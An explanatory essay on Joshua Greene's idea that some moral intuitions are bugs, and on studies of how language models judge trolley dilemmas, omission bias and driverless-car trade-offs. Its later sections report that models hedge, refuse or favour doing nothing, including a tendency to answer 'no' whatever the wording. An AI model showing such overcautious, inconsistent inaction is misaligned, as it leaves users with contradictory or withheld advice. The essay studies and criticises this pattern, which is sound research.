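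- **Directness.** Only 31% approved of the push, against 63% for the trapdoor switch.

Another slide equates the difference between a push and a switch with about 1,000,000 lives. Apparently, that many lives had to be at stake before people approved of a push as readily as they approved of the switch that saved five.

The case for calling these tendencies bugs is stronger for some than for others. Few people defend treating muscular force as morally relevant, but many would defend special duties to their family or community, and the heading "Us vs. Them" covers both such loyalties and prejudice.

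The slides list four options for programming ethics: deontic rules (rules about what is forbidden or required), utilitarian calculations, virtue acquisition and "humanoid hybrids". They close with the dilemma that designers who trust people's moral intuitions will copy their flaws along with their strengths, while designers who reject those intuitions will make people unhappy. Greene's answer, which is more a goal than a method, is that everyone, not just leaders and engineers, needs "more sophisticated moral thinking".

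### Rules, calculation and a judge between them

A year later, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) came closer to a design in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, which considers how machines that make decisions together with people could follow moral principles. They find limits in all three traditional approaches. Rules are easy to implement but rigid, calculating consequences is complex and error-prone, and virtue requires long training towards a standard that nobody can state.

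All three also seemed to require something like general intelligence, because a rule such as "don't lie" does not specify which movements or messages count as lying. This objection is weaker now that language models can recognise many lies and threats from a plain description.

The proposed hybrid is modeled on the human brain, particularly a process that weighs the emotional response to a push against the number of lives it would save. A machine could likewise begin with simple rules about actions and limited cost-benefit calculations, then learn more complex rules or learn when to trust its calculations. The paper also proposes "hard" constraints, which an agent could never break, and "soft" ones, which it could override if a bad act would still lead to good overall.

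The authors offer the hybrid as "just one example strategy" and leave open how the machine should learn which response to trust. If it learns from people's final verdicts, it will follow the aversion to pushing, as most people do, and so copy the bug about directness. Greene raises the same worry about human deliberation in his 2017 paper. Weighing good and bad inputs together may just produce a compromise between them, unless the person weighing them understands how the bad ones go wrong.

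In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Ethics, the Trolley Problem, and a Twitter Ghost Story* (2017), a podcast with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, Greene says that designers cannot avoid value judgments, because a machine's behaviour will favour some people's interests over others' whether or not anyone chose that result. Society can tell human drivers that they will face consequences for their mistakes and leave the rest to them, but someone has to train or program the right motivation into a car. A verbal rule about whom to favour is not enough, since designers must also specify *how much* priority those people get. The description of Greene's talk at the Aspen Ideas Festival (2017) similarly says that AI requires people "to formulate our values in more precise ways".

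Everyday norms matter too. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), Greene points out that a boss who asks an employee to solve a problem does not add a warning not to murder anybody or spend all the company's money. The employee takes that for granted. Greene calls such background assumptions loose but "very important", and worries about how to delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything.

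### Which intuitions has Greene named?

The table separates what Greene has said in discussions of AI from what follows only if one extends his general argument to machines.

| Intuition | Greene's general view | Connection with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday norms of cooperation within a group | Mostly trusts them | Named in part: the 2015 slides call the mechanisms of cooperation features, and the 2017 interview stresses unstated limits on delegated tasks |
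| Bias towards one's own group | Doubts it | Named as a bug in the slides |
| Weaker concern for distant people | Doubts it | Named as a bug in the slides |
| Insensitivity to large numbers | Doubts it | Named as a bug in the slides, with a question mark |
| Stronger aversion to direct harm | Doubts it | Named as a bug in the slides |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Doubts it, on weaker grounds | Inferred |
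| Actively ending a life is always wrong | Doubts it in some cases of terminal illness | Inferred |

The last row comes from Greene's interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *What do brains teach us about morality?* (2025). Asked which problems people are systematically bad at, Greene says that some people reject assisted dying even for a patient in agony with weeks to live, because actively ending a life feels like pushing someone off a footbridge.

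Even the entries marked "named" need care. Calling a tendency a bug in front of AI researchers comes close to saying that machines should not copy it. But Greene does not explain in the slides how to remove a bug without damaging a feature. For instance, the aversion to pushing people is useful in almost every situation except Greene's footbridge dilemma.

### Habits most of the time

In the 2017 paper, Greene treats consequentialism as the ultimate standard for judging ways of thinking. He does not propose that people or machines should always calculate consequences. He writes that constant calculation might itself have very bad consequences, given people's biases and limited abilities, and that it is probably best most of the time to rely on good moral habits.

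He makes the same point in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*, a podcast recorded at an AI conference in 2019. Greene would like to rename utilitarianism "deep pragmatism", because the old name makes people imagine everyone walking around with spreadsheets and "lousy estimates of the greater good". A deep pragmatist accounts for people's actual prejudices and limits. A driverless car that always minimised deaths could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off riding in such cars. Greene also prefers a norm of giving away 10% of one's income to one of giving away everything, because other people might adopt the 10% norm.

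An unpublished study that Greene describes to Eagleman suggests how someone might keep a moral habit and still overrule it. One of his undergraduates put the footbridge case to about fifty Buddhist monks in Tibet, and 80% approved of pushing the man. Patients with damage to emotional parts of the brain often give the same answer, but they seem to lack the feeling that pushing is horrible. The monks said they had that feeling, but that a sincere intention to save more lives could outweigh it. If we extend this to machines, the monks are a better model than the patients, because a machine that kept the aversion would still have it in ordinary cases where pushing someone saves nobody.

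## What happens when AI copies human moral judgments, and should it leave some out?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from vast amounts of human writing and then, usually, from people's ratings of their answers. Neither step separates sound moral intuitions from the ones Greene calls bugs. Researchers have given the models the same kinds of dilemmas that psychologists give people, so we can check which human distinctions the models have picked up.

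### Pushing and switching again

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All five approved of diverting the trolley in the switch case and labelled their reasoning "utilitarian". But GPT-5.5 added a point from the doctrine of double effect, that diverting the trolley does not use the worker as a means as directly as in some other trolley cases. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including footbridge cases.

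The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four older OpenAI models, two of them "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. One version of the prompt told the whole story and asked "Should I?" Another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of 100 answers that approved of sacrificing one person to save five.

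| Model | Switch, "Should I?" | Switch, "permissible?" | Push, "Should I?" | Push, "permissible?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 94 | 97 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o exaggerates the human pattern, since 31% of people approved of the push, according to Greene's slides. GPT-4o-mini's answers may not reflect any view about the act, because it answered "yes" to the switch case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". When a prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o approved just 14% of the time, mostly because it hedged or refused. It had approved 30% of the time on the same prompt nine days earlier.

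Greene links consequentialist judgments in people to controlled reasoning, so reasoning models might be expected to approve of the push more often. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found that o1-mini, a reasoning model, approved of it in 40.1% of answers, while GPT-4o never did. But the two models differ in many other ways. Madur made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within each model. Verdicts changed in only 1% to 9% of scenarios, though some models did very little extra reasoning.

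Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten small and mid-sized models explicit orders. All ten diverted the trolley in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of the runs, even after the researchers had told them to put minimising harm to humans first. The models complied far less often when the same order meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs.

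The push involves both personal force and harm as a means, so none of these comparisons can show which feature affects the models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the two separately in six models that accept both text and images. When the dilemmas came as text, the models were generally less likely to act if the harm was a means to the goal. For one of Meta's Llama models, the log odds of acting fell by 0.42, which would lower a 50% chance of acting to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect. When the dilemmas came as pictures, the effect disappeared in the Llama model. A person who objects to using people as means would presumably object in either format.

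### A preference for doing nothing

A model that refuses to push may simply favor inaction, as a person might. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this happened whether or not acting would break the rule, so respect for rules cannot explain it.

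Questions about helping others showed a similar difference. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on as before. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people hardly share. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

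In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. One question asks whether to tell the friend to do it, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both favors inaction without taking a consistent position on the deer. Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones of the same family, with 11% for a large Llama model and 49% for a small one.

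These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which AI personas representing five ethical theories disagreed, because they expected hard choices to encourage inaction. The average rate was about 30% in the scenarios they kept and 12% in a sample of those they discarded.

### Is training on human approval the cause?

There is experimental evidence that chatbot training causes omission bias in language models. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chatbot use showed both omission bias and the bias towards "no". The version trained only on text showed neither, nor did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, and chatbot training includes more than human ratings, so it does not show that training on human approval alone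 causes the biases. But it fits Greene's point that good learning requires a good trainer, since people who rate answers one at a time may never notice that a model contradicts itself.

Researchers can still only guess why models judge pushing differently from switching. Singh and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid output that resembles harm, but they did not compare their models with versions that lacked it. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models, which have no bodies to recoil from a push, have probably learned how people write about pushing, and that safety training may have strengthened the pattern. The trolley problem is also so famous that models may be repeating answers they have read.

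AI models weigh some details of moral dilemmas differently from people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then changed one detail by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative or friend. Spelling out the benefits changed most models' answers the most, but in a survey of 132 people, the personal relationship had the largest effect. It moved people's answers by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the benefits. In Greene's terms, these models show less of one human bias, partiality towards people close to us.

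Some apparent similarities and differences between models and people may come from how researchers present the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that language models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

Models that give unreliable verdicts may still identify the relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Lists by three leading models contained 84% to 89% of what philosophers had put on theirs. The experiments on omission bias test a different ability, which is weighing such considerations consistently.

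### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Removing an intuition from a machine has a drawback if people then refuse to use the machine. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online studies about driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In one of them, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy such cars but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what.

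They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. When participants rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car, the median was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. But their evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and actual buyers may care more about how often a car crashes than what it would do in a very rare emergency.

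In "Our Driverless Dilemma", a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Greene treats the problem as more philosophical than technical. A company will face criticism for being willing to kill its customers if its cars minimise deaths, and for accepting more deaths among everyone else if its cars always protect passengers. Greene argues that people have to make their values clear and consistent before they can put them into machines.

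The surveys show why "copy human morality" is an incomplete instruction. The same people say it is moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger and want to buy a car that would not, so the car's behavior would depend on whether it learned from their moral judgments or their buying preferences.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning might bring these two sets of preferences closer together. People using it consider what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous as a way to choose fair principles for a whole society.

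Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman applied the veil of ignorance to individual dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, published in 2019 as "Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good". In one dilemma, a hospital can save nine earthquake victims by taking oxygen away from one patient. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which would give them a 90% chance of survival if the hospital took the oxygen away and a 10% chance if it didn't. They then judged the ordinary version, in which everyone's position is known.

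People who had done this exercise were more likely to favour the greater good than people who had not. The effect also appeared in decisions about the footbridge case, a real donation to charity and a policy on driverless cars. Further experiments suggested that the impartial thinking mattered, not just the practice with probabilities.

The method has a practical appeal for Greene because nobody has to agree first that an intuition is a bug. But its results depend largely on the assumption that you have an equal chance of being each person, since anyone who wants to survive will then usually choose whatever saves the most people. The economist John Harsanyi used that assumption to defend utilitarianism. Rawls rejected it and argued that people behind the veil would protect basic liberties and the position of the worst off. A deontologist can add that the exercise treats ten separate people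 as one person taking a gamble. Huang, Greene and Bazerman found a way to change minds, which is useful for reaching agreement but doesn't prove that the new judgments are better.

### Should developers filter out the bugs?

One reason to keep the intuition against using others as a means is that people may trust an agent *because* it refuses to do so. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that participants saw people who gave deontological answers to sacrificial dilemmas as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in economic games. This makes some sense, since someone who would sacrifice you whenever that would save more people is a risky partner.

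Greene can count this loss of trust among the consequences. If an AI system does more good when people trust it, and they trust it only if it firmly refuses to use them, a consequentialist has a reason to build in the refusal. This is consistent with his view that good results may require fixed habits. The experiments concerned trust in people, though, and their findings may not carry over to machines. Participants in the driverless-car surveys wanted *other people's* cars to minimise deaths, so what they want from a machine may depend on whether they are the ones at risk.

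Another objection is that AI systems will make mistakes about consequences, and firm prohibitions limit the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system faces 100,000 situations, and that in 10 of them killing one person would save five. The system identifies all 10, but it also wrongly identifies 0.1% of the others, or about 100, as such emergencies. If it kills one person in each case, it saves a net 40 lives in the real emergencies and kills 100 people needlessly in the others. Although it is right 99.9% of the time, it does worse by 60 lives than a system that never kills anyone.

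Greene can accept this argument too, because it judges the prohibition by its results. It does not justify copying the human pattern, because a false alarm is just as deadly when the system diverts a trolley as when it pushes someone. The prohibition should therefore also cover the switch case, where most people and models approve of acting. Nor does the argument support a general preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging the same operation if it is not, a difference that no rule against killing explains.

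The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to decide which intuitions are errors. If developers decide, a few companies will impose their moral views on everyone who uses their systems. Copying every intuition doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing whose judgments to learn from is also a moral decision. Cheung and colleagues warn, in a passage 404 Media quotes, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI."

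Developers could leave out only the factors that practically nobody defends. The bias towards "no" is the clearest example, since it makes a model give opposite advice about the same choice. Personal force is another good candidate, but the distinction between means and side effects and special duties to family are not. This policy would not resolve most of the disagreement between Greene and the deontologists, but nobody would have to settle that disagreement before adopting it.

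Even when people agree on a correction, it may be hard to make. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, every model chose the wrong action in some cases both before and after receiving an explicit order of priorities, and these cases made up 14% to 27% of the total. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering, but some models then became too ready to act. Sauter and Schirmer had more success adjusting a model's internal activity, which let them raise or lower its sensitivity to context. They don't say how sensitive a model should be, so people still have to make that moral decision before using the method.

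Developers' current guidance combines firm limits with judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks them to serve what people value, within limits set by the company and under human oversight. The October 2026 version treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value and relies on the model's judgment where instructions run out. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally prefers judgment to rules but adds a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons. These constraints restrict Claude's own actions but don't require it to prevent such harms by every available means, so Claude can always satisfy them by refusing. On these few matters, Anthropic has deliberately adopted a distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it.
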